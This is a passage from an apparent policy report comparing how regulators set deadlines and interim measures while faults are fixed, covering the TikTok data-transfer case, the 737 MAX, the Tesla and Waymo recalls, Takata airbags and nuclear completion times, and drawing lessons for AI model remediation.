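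Mulcahy also inferred from the DPC's own timetable that it had not seen the risk as very urgent, so a little more delay would not greatly increase the risk. The inquiry had taken years, and the DPC had not used the GDPR's emergency procedure and had then allowed six more months for compliance.

This inference is fair but incomplete, since a long window can reflect a slow repair as well as a low risk. If a regulator gives a firm time to move thousands of jobs, a court may later hold that against the regulator as a sign that the risk was low. The regulator could reduce that danger by explaining, when it sets the deadline, how much of the time is for engineering and how much risk it is accepting in exchange.

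As conditions of the stay, TikTok had to pursue its appeal quickly, so that the court could hear it by March 2026, and tell all its users about the DPC's decision in plain language. Mulcahy reasoned that users who knew about the problem could at least decide whether to keep using the app, though he acknowledged that telling them would not make unlawful transfers lawful.

The DPC appealed against the stay and lost in the Supreme Court on April 30, 2026, but the court made such stays harder to get. Under the new test, described in Irish Legal News' *Test for interim stays on regulatory decisions of general effect reformulated*, a firm will normally need a strong case, where before an arguable one could be enough. Courts should rarely grant a stay that would substantially endanger the people a rule protects, and should treat the usual expense of complying as a cost of doing business in a regulated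 field. The Supreme Court left the stay in place largely because the High Court had already finished hearing TikTok's appeal.

Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026) explains that on June 3 the High Court upheld the finding that TikTok had broken the law, but cancelled the corrective orders and told the DPC to reconsider what to require. The DPC had refused to consider an expert opinion on Chinese law that TikTok submitted late in the inquiry. It had also failed to explain why Project Clover, TikTok's program of new data protections, did not justify a different order.

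TikTok introduced Project Clover during the inquiry and kept adding to it. The DPC argued that investigations would never end if it had to reopen its findings every time a firm changed something. That concern is reasonable, but a regulator that ignores recent changes may order a firm to fix something it has already fixed. The ruling suggests a compromise in which the regulator can set a cutoff date for finding the violation but must consider later changes when it decides on the remedy. Even this could be a lot of work if a developer updates its AI model every few weeks.

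On June 30, Stanciuc's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban* (2026) reported that TikTok could keep sending data to China while the DPC reconsidered the ban. On the same day, The News International's *TikTok liability upheld while data transfer ban faces regulatory review* (2026) reported that the DPC would decide on fresh sanctions "in the coming period". By then, seven months had passed since the original deadline.

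### How long each problem lasted

| Case | Time allowed before the conduct had to stop | What happened after the order |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | None | Italian access stopped almost at once and returned after 29 days, with changes |
| Meta, 2023 | Five months for new transfers, six for data already sent | Transfers continued, and a new agreement allowed them after two months |
| TikTok, 2025 | Six months after the appeal period | Transfers were still continuing 14 months after the decision |

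The three faults were not equally hard to fix, which may explain why compliance seems to have come much faster under the ban. OpenAI mostly had to write notices and build web forms, while TikTok said it had to reorganize a global workforce, and Meta could not change American surveillance law. OpenAI might also have finished within a month under an ordinary deadline.

Still, the ban probably helped, because it made delay harmful to OpenAI. The company was losing its Italian users every day, so it asked for terms within about a week. As a foreign company, it had 60 days to challenge the April order in court, twice as long as ChatGPT was offline. TikTok, by contrast, benefited from delay. It could keep its operations as they were while it litigated, so an appeal was worth bringing even if it was likely to fail.

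The regulators' choices had several causes. The Garante treated its concerns, including unverified access by children, as urgent. OpenAI also had no European headquarters at the time, so the Garante could act without waiting for a lead regulator in another country. The DPC, by contrast, had to consult its counterparts across Europe before making a final order against Meta or TikTok. The GDPR has an emergency route that allows a regulator to impose measures in its own country for up to three months, but counsel told Mulcahy that regulators use it only in truly exceptional cases.

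The type of order also mattered. Blocking ChatGPT in Italy was crude but easy to reverse, and the Garante could do it before proving anything. TikTok could not have moved thousands of jobs and then moved them back without paying for both moves. The stay looks more defensible in hindsight because the High Court eventually found fault with the orders, though not with the finding that TikTok had broken the law.

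Taking an AI model offline is closer to the Italian case. The developer loses revenue and some customers, but it can switch the model back on within hours if the regulator turns out to be wrong. A court that weighed the harms as Mulcahy did would therefore have less reason to pause an order to withdraw a model, especially if the regulator showed that people were already using a jailbreak to do harm.

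## The Boeing 737 MAX between its two crashes

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines to add a procedure to their flight manuals, and it let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software involved in the crash. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, also a 737 MAX, crashed on March 10, 2019, before the new software was ready, killing 157 people.

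The fullest account of those months is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it and openly criticized both Boeing and the FAA, but they drew on internal documents and interviews with the officials involved.

### The fault and the first directive

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which make the nose more likely to rise when the plane is already at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushes the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on one angle sensor at a time, so if that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down unnecessarily. A pilot could counter it with a switch on the control column,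 but it could start again five seconds later. On the Lion Air flight, it activated more than 20 times. To stop it for good, the crew had to use two cutout switches. Most pilots didn't know MCAS existed, because Boeing had removed it from the crew manual in 2016 with the FAA's approval.

The FAA's emergency directive of November 7, later published as *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), gave US operators three days to revise their manuals. Pilots who saw certain signs of a bad sensor reading had to follow the existing checklist for a "runaway stabilizer". The FAA put the cost at $85 per plane, or $3,825 for all 45 MAX planes then registered in the United States. It called the directive an interim action but set no date for a permanent fix. It also let Boeing keep delivering planes with the old software. Boeing delivered nearly 150 between the two crashes, bringing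 the worldwide fleet to 387.

The directive did not mention MCAS either. FAA engineers had named it in a draft, but the agency removed the reference. Stephen Dickson, who later became the FAA's administrator, told Congress that an unfamiliar name could have confused pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force who studies how people work with machines, disagreed. She pointed out that an MCAS failure looks different from an ordinary runaway stabilizer, so sending pilots to the runaway stabilizer checklist slowed their diagnosis. She also noted that the FAA had required no training. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on November 10, after many had asked for information.

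### The estimate of 15 more crashes

On December 3, FAA staff estimated the danger with the agency's usual method, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). In simplified form, the calculation is:

expected crashes = N × T × s × h

N is the number of planes, T is the number of years each one flies, s is the rate per plane per year at which false sensor readings set off MCAS, and h is the share of crews who then fail to respond properly. To estimate deaths, the FAA multiplied the number of crashes by the number of people on board and then by 1.05, to allow for five deaths on the ground for every 100 in the air.

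The FAA assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 planes and set h at 1 in 100. The House committee gives the fleet's life as 30 years, while Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives about 45. The article puts the exact result at 15.4 fatal accidents. That meant more than 2,900 predicted deaths if Boeing never fixed the software, even with the November directive in force. Representative Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee, said similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted 10 or fewer fatal accidents.

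The FAA calculated this figure and still let the planes fly. It used the figure to judge a fleet without a fix, and it had already decided that Boeing must change the design. The decision to let the planes fly in the meantime depended on the risk before the change, when the fleet would be small and the time short. On the FAA's form for a review board on December 11, staff wrote that "fleet risk is sufficiently low to allow continued operations" until airlines had installed the new design. The form is in the hearing record of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020).

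Some rough arithmetic shows how they could reach that view. If 4,800 planes each fly for 30 years, 15.4 crashes is one for every 9,350 plane-years of service. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019, eight months after the directive. If deliveries continued at the same pace, the fleet would have averaged about 370 planes over that time and built up about 250 plane-years of service. The chance of another crash before the fix would then be about 1 in 40. Boeing did its own TARAM calculation in November, also using the fleet size it expected before the fix.

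Clymer and colleagues' safety case for AI uses the same test. A 1 in 40 chance of losing an airliner to a known fault still seems very high, but it is much easier to defend than 15 crashes.

The result also depended on h, the share of crews who would fail to respond properly. If h had been one half, with the other inputs unchanged, the expected number of crashes before July would have been about 1.3. The FAA had little basis for choosing between 1 in 100 and a much worse figure. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* reports that the Department of Transportation's inspector general later criticized the lack of quantifiable data on human performance, and that the FAA's guidance on assessing risk after an accident was a decade old. A National Academy of Sciences review found that staff lacked training and expertise in TARAM, according to FLYING's *Report Finds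 Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems*.

It is unclear how far up the FAA the estimate went. The agency refused to tell the committee who had known about it, and the agency's head of safety, Ali Bahrami, said he was not familiar with the details.

### The officials' case for continued flight

Bahrami mainly argued that cockpit design assumes pilots will act when something fails. Pilots already had a procedure for a runaway stabilizer and had trained for it. He accepted that the directive was only an interim measure, but Boeing had started redesigning the software straight after the Lion Air crash. In February 2019, he and other FAA officials told DeFazio that the crash was a "one-off".

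Dickson defended the decision by telling the committee that the FAA hadn't known the root cause of the accident at the time. Investigators did take a year to finish their report. But in later written answers, he confirmed that the agency knew after the crash that a faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down, and that it had settled on a design change by the time it issued the directive. The remaining uncertainty was mostly about how the crew and the airline had contributed.

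An FAA spokesman also argued that analyses like the December one tend to overstate risk because they use the most conservative approach, according to ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*. But a conservative value for one input can't make up for an optimistic value for another, and the assumption that 99 out of 100 crews would succeed was optimistic.

Bahrami's argument about pilots is stronger than it may look in hindsight. Airliners fly with many possible failures that only the crew can handle, and if a regulator grounded a fleet for each of them, very few planes would fly. But the argument holds only if pilots can handle the failure in question. The inspector general found that the FAA's steps after the accidents were consistent with its usual process, HSToday reports. So the agency broke none of its own rules by letting the MAX fly, and following the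 same process more closely would not have prevented the second crash.

### Pilots as the interim measure

The November directive did not prevent MCAS from activating by mistake, so it reduced the risk only if pilots recognized the problem and responded in time. According to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), the FAA concluded that 99 out of 100 crews could follow the directive and react within 10 seconds.

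In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation in a simulator, and he described the result as catastrophic. FAA guidance assumes that pilots will recognize and react to a runaway stabilizer in four seconds. Boeing noted the test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but it told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it could find no record of having shared the result with the FAA. One slow response doesn't prove that most crews would fail, but it was a strong reason to test more pilots, because a test pilot in a simulator has better chances than an airline crew taken by surprise.

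A real failure was also more confusing than the checklist suggested. Within seconds, the false reading could make the control column shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing hadn't accounted for so many alerts when it assumed pilots would respond in four seconds. A 2016 dissertation by Michael Gillen at the University of North Dakota concluded that pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to recover their full mental abilities after a startling event. The FAA's list of signs included an alert that the two angle sensors disagreed, but this alert worked on fewer than 20% of the planes. Boeing had known about that defect since August 2017.

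Boeing's safety review board took the risk of pilots responding wrongly more seriously than the company's public statements suggested. On November 15 it classified the fault as a safety issue affecting the whole plane, because it judged the chance of losing an aircraft through "inappropriate" crew response to be more than one in a billion per flight. Yet in January 2019, when the FAA asked what training pilots would need for the revised MCAS, Boeing proposed only written material. The FAA agreed to evaluate this proposal in simulators on March 13, but the second crash happened on March 10.

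Simulator trials with ordinary airline crews in November would have been a much better basis for the decision. The FAA could have given crews the new manual page, triggered the fault without warning and counted how many recovered. If an AI developer keeps a faulty model running and relies on human reviewers to catch misuse, it can run a similar check by planting dangerous requests among the real ones.

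The MAX now relies on pilots to handle another fault until a permanent fix is installed. In two incidents in 2023, a feature of its engines released smoke into the aircraft. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* reports that flight simulators did not reproduce the smoke properly, so pilots could not practice for it realistically. The inspector general also urged the FAA to monitor how long the fix takes to install, since every new plane adds to the work.

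### A repair date that kept moving

On November 27, 2018, a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that the changes to MCAS would take "maybe six weeks-ish". The table compares later expectations with that estimate.

| Who expected it, and when | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Boeing official, November 2018 | Early January 2019 |
| FAA, after the first crash | July 2019 |
| Boeing, late 2019 | December 2019 |
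| Actual approval | November 2020 |

Each delay would have raised the risk of continued flight. Under the FAA's assumptions, the chance of a crash was about 1 in 300 in the first six weeks after that meeting and about 1 in 40 over the eight months to July. It would have been about 1 in 8 over two years, with deliveries continuing. An interim measure that looks adequate for six weeks may therefore be far too weak for two years, even if the fault doesn't change.

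Some of the later delay came from a much wider repair. Investigators and regulators identified seven safety issues that had contributed to the crashes, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020), and Boeing moved to a design that used two flight control computers at once. In January 2020 the computers failed to start up properly on a test plane with the new software. Boeing might have released a narrower fix sooner if the second crash hadn't happened, but it was already two months past its six-week estimate when the Ethiopian plane crashed.

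The FAA had no mechanism that required a new decision when a deadline was missed. It could have let the permission to fly lapse in January unless Boeing justified an extension, or capped the total risk in advance, as American nuclear regulators do for reactors. Stopping deliveries would also have limited the danger while letting airlines keep flying the planes they already had.

### Boeing as the source of evidence

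The FAA based its November directive on Boeing's analysis. The DOT Office of Inspector General found that the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the MCAS software until after the first accident.

On December 17, 2018, Boeing presented its own review of how it had developed MCAS. Boeing had identified the possibility of false sensor data but had not analyzed it in its assessment of single and multiple failures. It had also made MCAS more powerful during flight testing without redoing that assessment, and had judged repeated activations to be no worse than one. Boeing still concluded that it had broken no rule. An FAA office drafted its own review by February 8 and also found no violation. Both may have been right about the rules, but compliance with them was a poor guide to whether the plane was safe to fly that winter.

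The FAA still wanted more data after the second crash. On March 11 it told other countries it had no basis for action, and on the evening of March 12 its acting administrator said its review showed "no systemic performance issues". By then China, Britain, France, Germany, Australia and others had grounded the plane, treating two similar crashes of a new model within five months as reason enough to stop flights until it was shown to be safe.

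On the morning of March 13, Boeing called Bahrami and showed him the flight paths of the two planes laid over each other. It also told him that a part from the crash site showed the wing flaps had been up, the condition in which MCAS can activate. Bahrami advised the acting administrator to ground the fleet, and the FAA did so that afternoon. The inspector general found that the FAA had waited to obtain and interpret better data, and had not overruled its own staff. This makes the delay look more honest, but the agency still depended heavily on Boeing, which supplied the analysis behind the decision to keep the planes flying and much of the evidence for grounding them.

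### The door plug and the conditions for return

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The airline had received the plane about two months earlier (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2024). The next day, before investigators had established the cause, the FAA grounded 737-9s with the same kind of plug. In 2018, by contrast, it had treated an unfinished investigation as a reason to let the fleet keep flying.

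The agency had learned from 2019, but the 2024 decision was also easier. Pilots can't prevent a panel from coming off, so there was no crew procedure to offer as an interim measure. The likely repair was also quick. Airlines had to inspect the plugs, bolts and fittings on each plane and correct any problems, and the first planes were back in service about three weeks after the accident. A grounding in November 2018 would have lasted months at least, and officials who believed the fix was six weeks away were strongly tempted to wait for it.

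The conditions for ending the first grounding were much heavier, because the fault was in the design of every plane. The FAA (2020) required airlines to:

- install new flight control software and new display software
- add new and revised procedures to the flight manual
- change the routing of the stabilizer's wiring
- test the angle sensors
- make a readiness flight

These conditions replaced the November 2018 directive, so the "interim" measure formally remained in force for two years. In 2024 the FAA inspected and cleared planes one at a time. It also audited the 737-9 production line and its suppliers and considered having an independent third party oversee Boeing's inspections and quality system, steps it announced soon after the accident.

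There was good reason to want someone else to do the checking. In tests before the MAX returned in 2020, FAA staff used a simulator to measure how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The assumption about that reaction time had mattered most in 2018, and the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced the new tests too.

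## Tesla's Autopilot recall and cars that stayed on the road

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing kept delivering new MAX planes with the faulty software. An American carmaker would have had to stop, because once it recalls a model, its dealers may not hand over unrepaired new cars of that model. Existing owners can usually keep driving theirs.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars over their Autopilot driver-assistance system and began repairing them with an over-the-air software update. Less than five months later, the US auto safety regulator was investigating crashes in cars that already had the update.

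### How an American recall works

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates possible defects in two stages, a preliminary evaluation and then a deeper engineering analysis. Most recalls are formally voluntary. According to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*, if NHTSA finds a defect and the manufacturer refuses to act, a panel considers whether to force a recall.

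An automaker that decides its cars have a safety defect has five working days to tell NHTSA and another 60 days to write to owners. It must then repair the cars for free, replace them or, in rare cases, buy them back. The law sets no general deadline for repairing every car. If the automaker hasn't fixed a car properly within 60 days, that counts as evidence of unreasonable delay, but the 60 days start only when the owner brings the car in.

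NHTSA does not have to approve a remedy before the manufacturer releases it. If the agency later doubts that the remedy works, it can open an investigation called a recall query.

Large rental companies have to take recalled cars out of service until the cars are repaired, but private owners don't, and dealers can generally sell used cars with open recalls. In the worst cases, owners receive a "Do Not Drive" warning, which they can still ignore. RecallCheck's *Vehicle Safety Recalls* explains that this warning means NHTSA cannot recommend using the car at all.

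Treating sold and unsold cars differently is defensible, because a halt to sales puts pressure on the maker, while a ban on driving mostly hurts people who need their cars to get to work. But sold cars are just as dangerous as unsold cars of the same model, so halting sales only stops the total risk from growing.

### What was wrong with Autopilot

Autopilot combines cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver has to watch the road throughout and be ready to take over. NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after 11 incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas using Autosteer.

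NHTSA eventually reviewed 956 crashes. Its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) explains that the agency set 489 aside, for example because there was too little data or because another driver was at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to react to. All 14 deaths and 49 of the 54 injuries that NHTSA counted were in these frontal crashes, according to its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). In another 145, the car left a slippery road. In the other 111, the driver accidentally switched off Autosteer, usually leaving cruise control on, and the car ran off the road.

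NHTSA concluded that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it but did too little to keep them paying attention. This created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. As with the MAX, the fault lay partly in how people responded to the software, which is much harder to test than whether a calculation is correct.

NHTSA presented its findings to Tesla in meetings that began in October 2023. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) states that the company did not agree with the agency's analysis but decided on December 5 to carry out a recall "in the interest of resolving" the investigation. Tesla filed the report on December 12, the last day allowed. By then NHTSA had been investigating for 28 months, and drivers could use Autopilot throughout that time.

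### The five-part remedy

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists the changes in the update:

- an optional setting that turns Autopilot on with one pull of a lever, so that an accidental override cancels the cruise control as well as the steering and the driver notices the car slowing down
- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and similar controls, when the driver is using Autopilot off the highway
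- closer monitoring of the driver just after Autopilot starts
- a one-week suspension from Autopilot after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the car has a working cabin camera
- larger warnings, placed higher on the screen in two of the models

None of the five specifically addressed slippery roads, where almost a third of the relevant crashes had happened. Tesla released an update to reduce such crashes, but not as part of the recall. The remedy also left Autosteer available on ordinary streets, although Tesla's report says the basic version is intended for controlled-access highways.

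Tesla began installing the new software in cars on the production line at midday on December 7, two days after it agreed to the recall, so the ban on selling unrepaired cars cost it very little. The ban can be expensive for a carmaker that has to wait months for a part, but it gives regulators much less leverage over one that can install its remedy quickly. The ban also stops applying to each car once the remedy is installed, before anyone has shown that the remedy works.

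Owners' cars took longer to repair. Cars with a cabin camera and newer computers got the update first, according to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 1,821,966 repaired cars for the first quarter of 2024, or 90% of the total. By the end of 2025, 98.8% had been repaired and about 24,000 had not.

### Crashes in updated cars

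On April 25, 2024, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query into the remedy. It had identified 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), the notice that opened the query, lists no injuries or deaths among them. The 20 crashes were of the same three types as before:

| Type of crash | Before the recall | In updated cars |
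|---|---|---|
| Front of the car hit something in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Car lost grip on a slippery road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Driver cancelled Autosteer by accident | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |

The proportions are almost identical. If the single-pull setting had prevented most accidental overrides, for example, crashes of that type should make up a smaller share after the update. But 20 crashes is a very small sample, and the proportions would also stay the same if the update had prevented half the crashes of each type.

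The total of 20 crashes is also hard to interpret without the distance people drove on Autopilot, so NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the update. Even with exact mileage, a count of 20 could, by chance, come from a true average anywhere from about 12 to 31. That range is too wide to distinguish a useless remedy from one that prevents a quarter of crashes.

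At its research center, NHTSA tested cars with the cabin camera covered and found no difference in when driver warnings began before and after the update. This suggests that the remedy did little for drivers who blocked the camera, and perhaps for cars that had none. The tests don't show whether the update helped in cars where the camera could see the driver.

NHTSA also found that the single-pull setting was off by default in cars already on the road. Owners had to turn it on in a menu, and testers could switch it on or off while driving. The setting was the part of the remedy aimed most directly at accidental overrides, but drivers who didn't know about the problem had little reason to look for it.

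After sending out the recall update, Tesla changed the sensitivity of the extra attention checks that follow the start of Autopilot. NHTSA wanted to know why, and why Tesla had left the update for slippery roads and another for turn lanes out of the recall. These changes make the remedy harder to judge, because if crashes fell in the spring of 2024, the cause could be the recall update, a later revision of it or a different update. AI developers face the same problem when they change a model and its classifiers every few days.

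### A query with no deadline

NHTSA gave Tesla until July 1, 2024 to answer its questions and later extended the deadline for some attachments to September 4. RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations*, an undated third-party list, shows the query as open. Tesla's cars kept Autopilot throughout the query.

NHTSA can close a software case faster when the harm is small. In early 2025 it opened an investigation into a Tesla feature that lets owners move a parked car by phone, and it closed the case in April 2026 after Tesla had updated the software. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports about 100 crashes, all apparently minor, and no injuries. A mistake about that fix would probably do little harm, whereas wrongly clearing Autopilot could kill people. That danger is a good reason for NHTSA to be careful, but also a reason not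 to leave the question open for years.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the recall fix worked. Carmakers must report a crash if a system like Autopilot was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Tesla's monthly reports rose from 135 in March 2026 to 236 in July, including four fatal crashes (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*). But these totals combine Autopilot with Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system outside the scope of the regulator's query into the recall, and they don't adjust for miles driven. Tesla also blacked out the software version in the reports on the four fatal crashes, so researchers can't tell from them which fixes each car had.

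### Delivering a fix and verifying it

Delivering a fix to every affected unit is a separate step from verifying that the fault is gone. With machinery, the two steps often happen close together, because a mechanic who replaces a broken part can see that the new one is sound. But a carmaker can install a software update on every car long before anyone knows whether it works.

Waymo's recall of its driverless taxis, which had driven past stopped school buses, shows this even more clearly than Tesla's. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* says the company validated a software fix and then installed it on all the affected vehicles between November 5 and 17, 2025. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) puts the number of vehicles at 3,067. Waymo finished installing the fix more than three weeks before it filed the recall.

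The violations continued even after Waymo tested its software on the district's buses in December. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026, the latest on January 12. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, noting that most of the incidents reported in its investigation had happened after the fix. That may partly reflect the longer period after the fix, so the update may still have prevented some violations. But it clearly didn't remove the fault, and Waymo's own validation had failed to reveal this.

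The recall of airbags made by the Japanese supplier Takata had the opposite problem. Heat and humidity slowly broke down the propellant in the inflators, which could then burst in a crash and spray metal at the people in the car. The remedy was a new inflator of a sound design, which left little to verify once it was installed, but manufacturers couldn't make enough of them, and many owners of older cars didn't respond to recall letters. The recalls began in 2008 and grew to cover about 67 million inflators in the United States, where burst inflators have killed at least 28 people. At the end of 2018, about a third of the roughly 50 million then under recall still needed replacing. NHTSA sent parts first to the cars at highest risk, and in 2016 it urged owners of certain Hondas and Acuras from 2001 to 2003 not to drive them except to a dealer, because tests suggested that their inflators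 had up to a 50% chance of bursting in a crash.

Unlike Takata, an AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can deliver a new classifier to every user within minutes. Most of its remediation window should therefore go to developing and verifying the fix, and a window that ends when the update goes live would end too early.

A firm still needn't hold back an update until someone has verified it. A partial fix is usually better than none, and Tesla was right to send its update out quickly. But NHTSA could have asked some of its questions before accepting the update as the remedy. In a letter of May 2024, it asked whether Tesla had tested the single-pull setting on human participants and whether Tesla had predicted what share of crashes the setting would prevent. If Tesla had answered these questions in December 2023, everyone would have had a prediction to check the crash reports against.

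### Switching off the feature

Tesla could have turned Autosteer off until tests showed that the new warnings worked, either everywhere or only on the ordinary streets for which it wasn't designed. Boeing had no similar interim measure, because an airline can't fly a MAX without its flight control software, while a Tesla drives normally with Autopilot off. The one-week suspensions in Tesla's remedy show that its software can withdraw the feature from a particular driver.

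The main argument against switching Autopilot off is that it might prevent more crashes than it causes. Tesla has long published figures showing fewer crashes per mile with the system on, but drivers use it mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer. Even if the figures were right for highways, they would be a poor reason to leave it on elsewhere.

Waymo used a limit of this kind in 2026, when it recalled its taxis because they could drive into standing water on faster roads. While the final remedy was still in development, Waymo tightened its limits on the weather in which the cars could operate and updated their maps. Every affected vehicle had these changes by April 20, according to NHTSA.

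The Austin school district had asked for something similar in 2025, when it wanted Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school. An NHTSA official asked the company by email whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Pausing for a few hours a day would have covered most of the danger whether or not the new software worked, and the taxis could still have run the rest of the time.

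## How long a nuclear plant may run with safety equipment out of service

An American nuclear plant's license sets in advance how long the plant may keep running with a broken safety system. This limit is called the completion time. If the operators haven't restored the system by then, they must shut the plant down.

The technical specifications, an appendix to each reactor's operating license, limit how long a plant may run with safety equipment out of service. Lochbaum's *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5* (2013), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, explains that the specifications include safety limits on key measurements. A plant that exceeds one must shut down and can't restart without formal permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), so it gets no remediation window. The specifications also contain "limiting conditions for operation", which set the minimum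 equipment that has to work. Under federal regulations (eCFR), a plant that doesn't meet one of these conditions must shut down or take the remedial action its specifications permit. The deadline for that action is called the completion time.

Suppose a plant has two emergency generators and needs only one in a power cut. If one fails, the plant can still cope, but it no longer has a spare. It may keep running for a limited time while it repairs the generator. These limits, called completion times, are normally 8, 12, 24 or 72 hours, or 7 or 14 days.

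Under one plant's specifications, published by the NRC, operators who must shut down the reactor have eight hours to reach hot shutdown, in which the nuclear reaction has stopped, and another 30 hours to cool it.

A completion time usually starts when the plant discovers the fault. If a standby pump is tested once a month and is equally likely to fail at any time, it will have been broken for about two weeks on average when a test finds the fault. That is longer than most completion times, so a short repair deadline does little good without frequent tests.

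### Calculating the added risk

In the NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023), guidance for its staff, the agency explains that completion times rest on engineering judgment, typical repair times and, in some cases, calculated risk. The calculation matters most when a plant asks for a longer completion time. Regulatory Guide 1.177, the NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2011), gives a voluntary method for justifying such a request:

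added risk = (F₁ − F₀) × t

F₀ is the normal frequency of core damage, meaning severe damage to the reactor's fuel. F₁ is the frequency with the equipment out of service, and t is the length of the outage in years. Both frequencies come from a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that adds up the combinations of failures that could damage the core. To find F₁, engineers mark that equipment as failed and run the model again.

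Suppose a plant's normal frequency is 1 in 100,000 per year and rises to 5 in 100,000 when a certain pump is out of service. The difference is 4 in 100,000 per year, so seven days without the pump add a risk of 0.00004 × 7/365, or about 7.7 in 10 million.

Under the 2011 revision of the guide, an added risk of less than 1 in a million counts as small for a single outage. The example plant would reach that limit after about nine days, when the broken pump would have added as much risk as the plant normally runs in five weeks. For a one-time extension, the NRC may accept an added risk of up to 1 in 100,000 if the plant also takes effective measures to reduce the risk. The NRC issued another revision in January 2021, so a plant applying now would have to check its request against the newer text.

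The table shows how quickly the allowed time shrinks as the fault gets worse, for a plant with the same normal frequency.

| Core-damage frequency with the equipment out, per year | Time to reach 1 in a million | Time to reach 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100,000 | 37 days | 1 year |
| 5 in 100,000 | 9 days | 3 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 days | 6 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 hours | 4 days |

A second calculation covers large early releases, in which radioactive material escapes before people nearby can leave. The formula is the same but the limits are ten times stricter. This calculation matters for equipment that keeps radioactive material inside the building, because a fault there may make the consequences of core damage much worse without changing its likelihood.

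The limit of 1 in a million applies to each outage, and technical specifications don't usually restrict how many outages a plant can have. Ten outages in a year, each just under the limit, would roughly double the example plant's annual risk. The NRC therefore also considers how a permanent change to a completion time would affect the plant's overall core-damage frequency.

The NRC doesn't treat these limits as exact pass marks, and it tells plants not to base requests on the risk model alone. A plant must also show that it keeps several independent layers of protection and adequate safety margins, because a model can include only the failures that someone has thought of. Still, the NRC can compare each result with a stated limit, whereas the FAA seems to have had no such limit when it estimated the risk of the 737 MAX.

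### Failure data and their limits

The calculation depends on records of how often equipment fails. One older NRC analysis, for example, used records of 39 losses of feedwater, the main water supply to the reactor, in 66 plant-years of operation. Engineers can estimate F₀ and F₁ from decades of such records from many similar plants, but AI developers can't yet do the same for their models.

The NRC argues that calculations about completion times are also less sensitive to uncertainty than those about new designs, because a longer outage exposes the plant to more of a familiar risk and the same errors tend to affect both F₀ and F₁. But shared errors can still change the result. If both frequencies are really three times the estimates, so is the difference between them, and the example plant would reach the limit after three days instead of nine.

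The reason for an outage can also change the result. If a pump broke, its twin may have the same defect, so F₁ should be higher than when a healthy pump is out for planned maintenance. The NRC expects plants to account for this difference.

A plant has no record of performance under a longer completion time before it gets one, so it generally has to assume that the equipment will fail as often as before. The NRC deals with this by monitoring the results after the change. If the equipment performs poorly, the plant should take corrective action, which can include shortening the completion time again.

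### Compensating measures and other faults

A plant can offset some of the added risk with compensating measures, the nuclear industry's version of interim measures. It can test the remaining pump before taking the other out of service, postpone work on related systems, or improve procedures and training. The plant can't count anything it was already doing. If the NRC approves the request, the measures become part of the basis for the plant's license.

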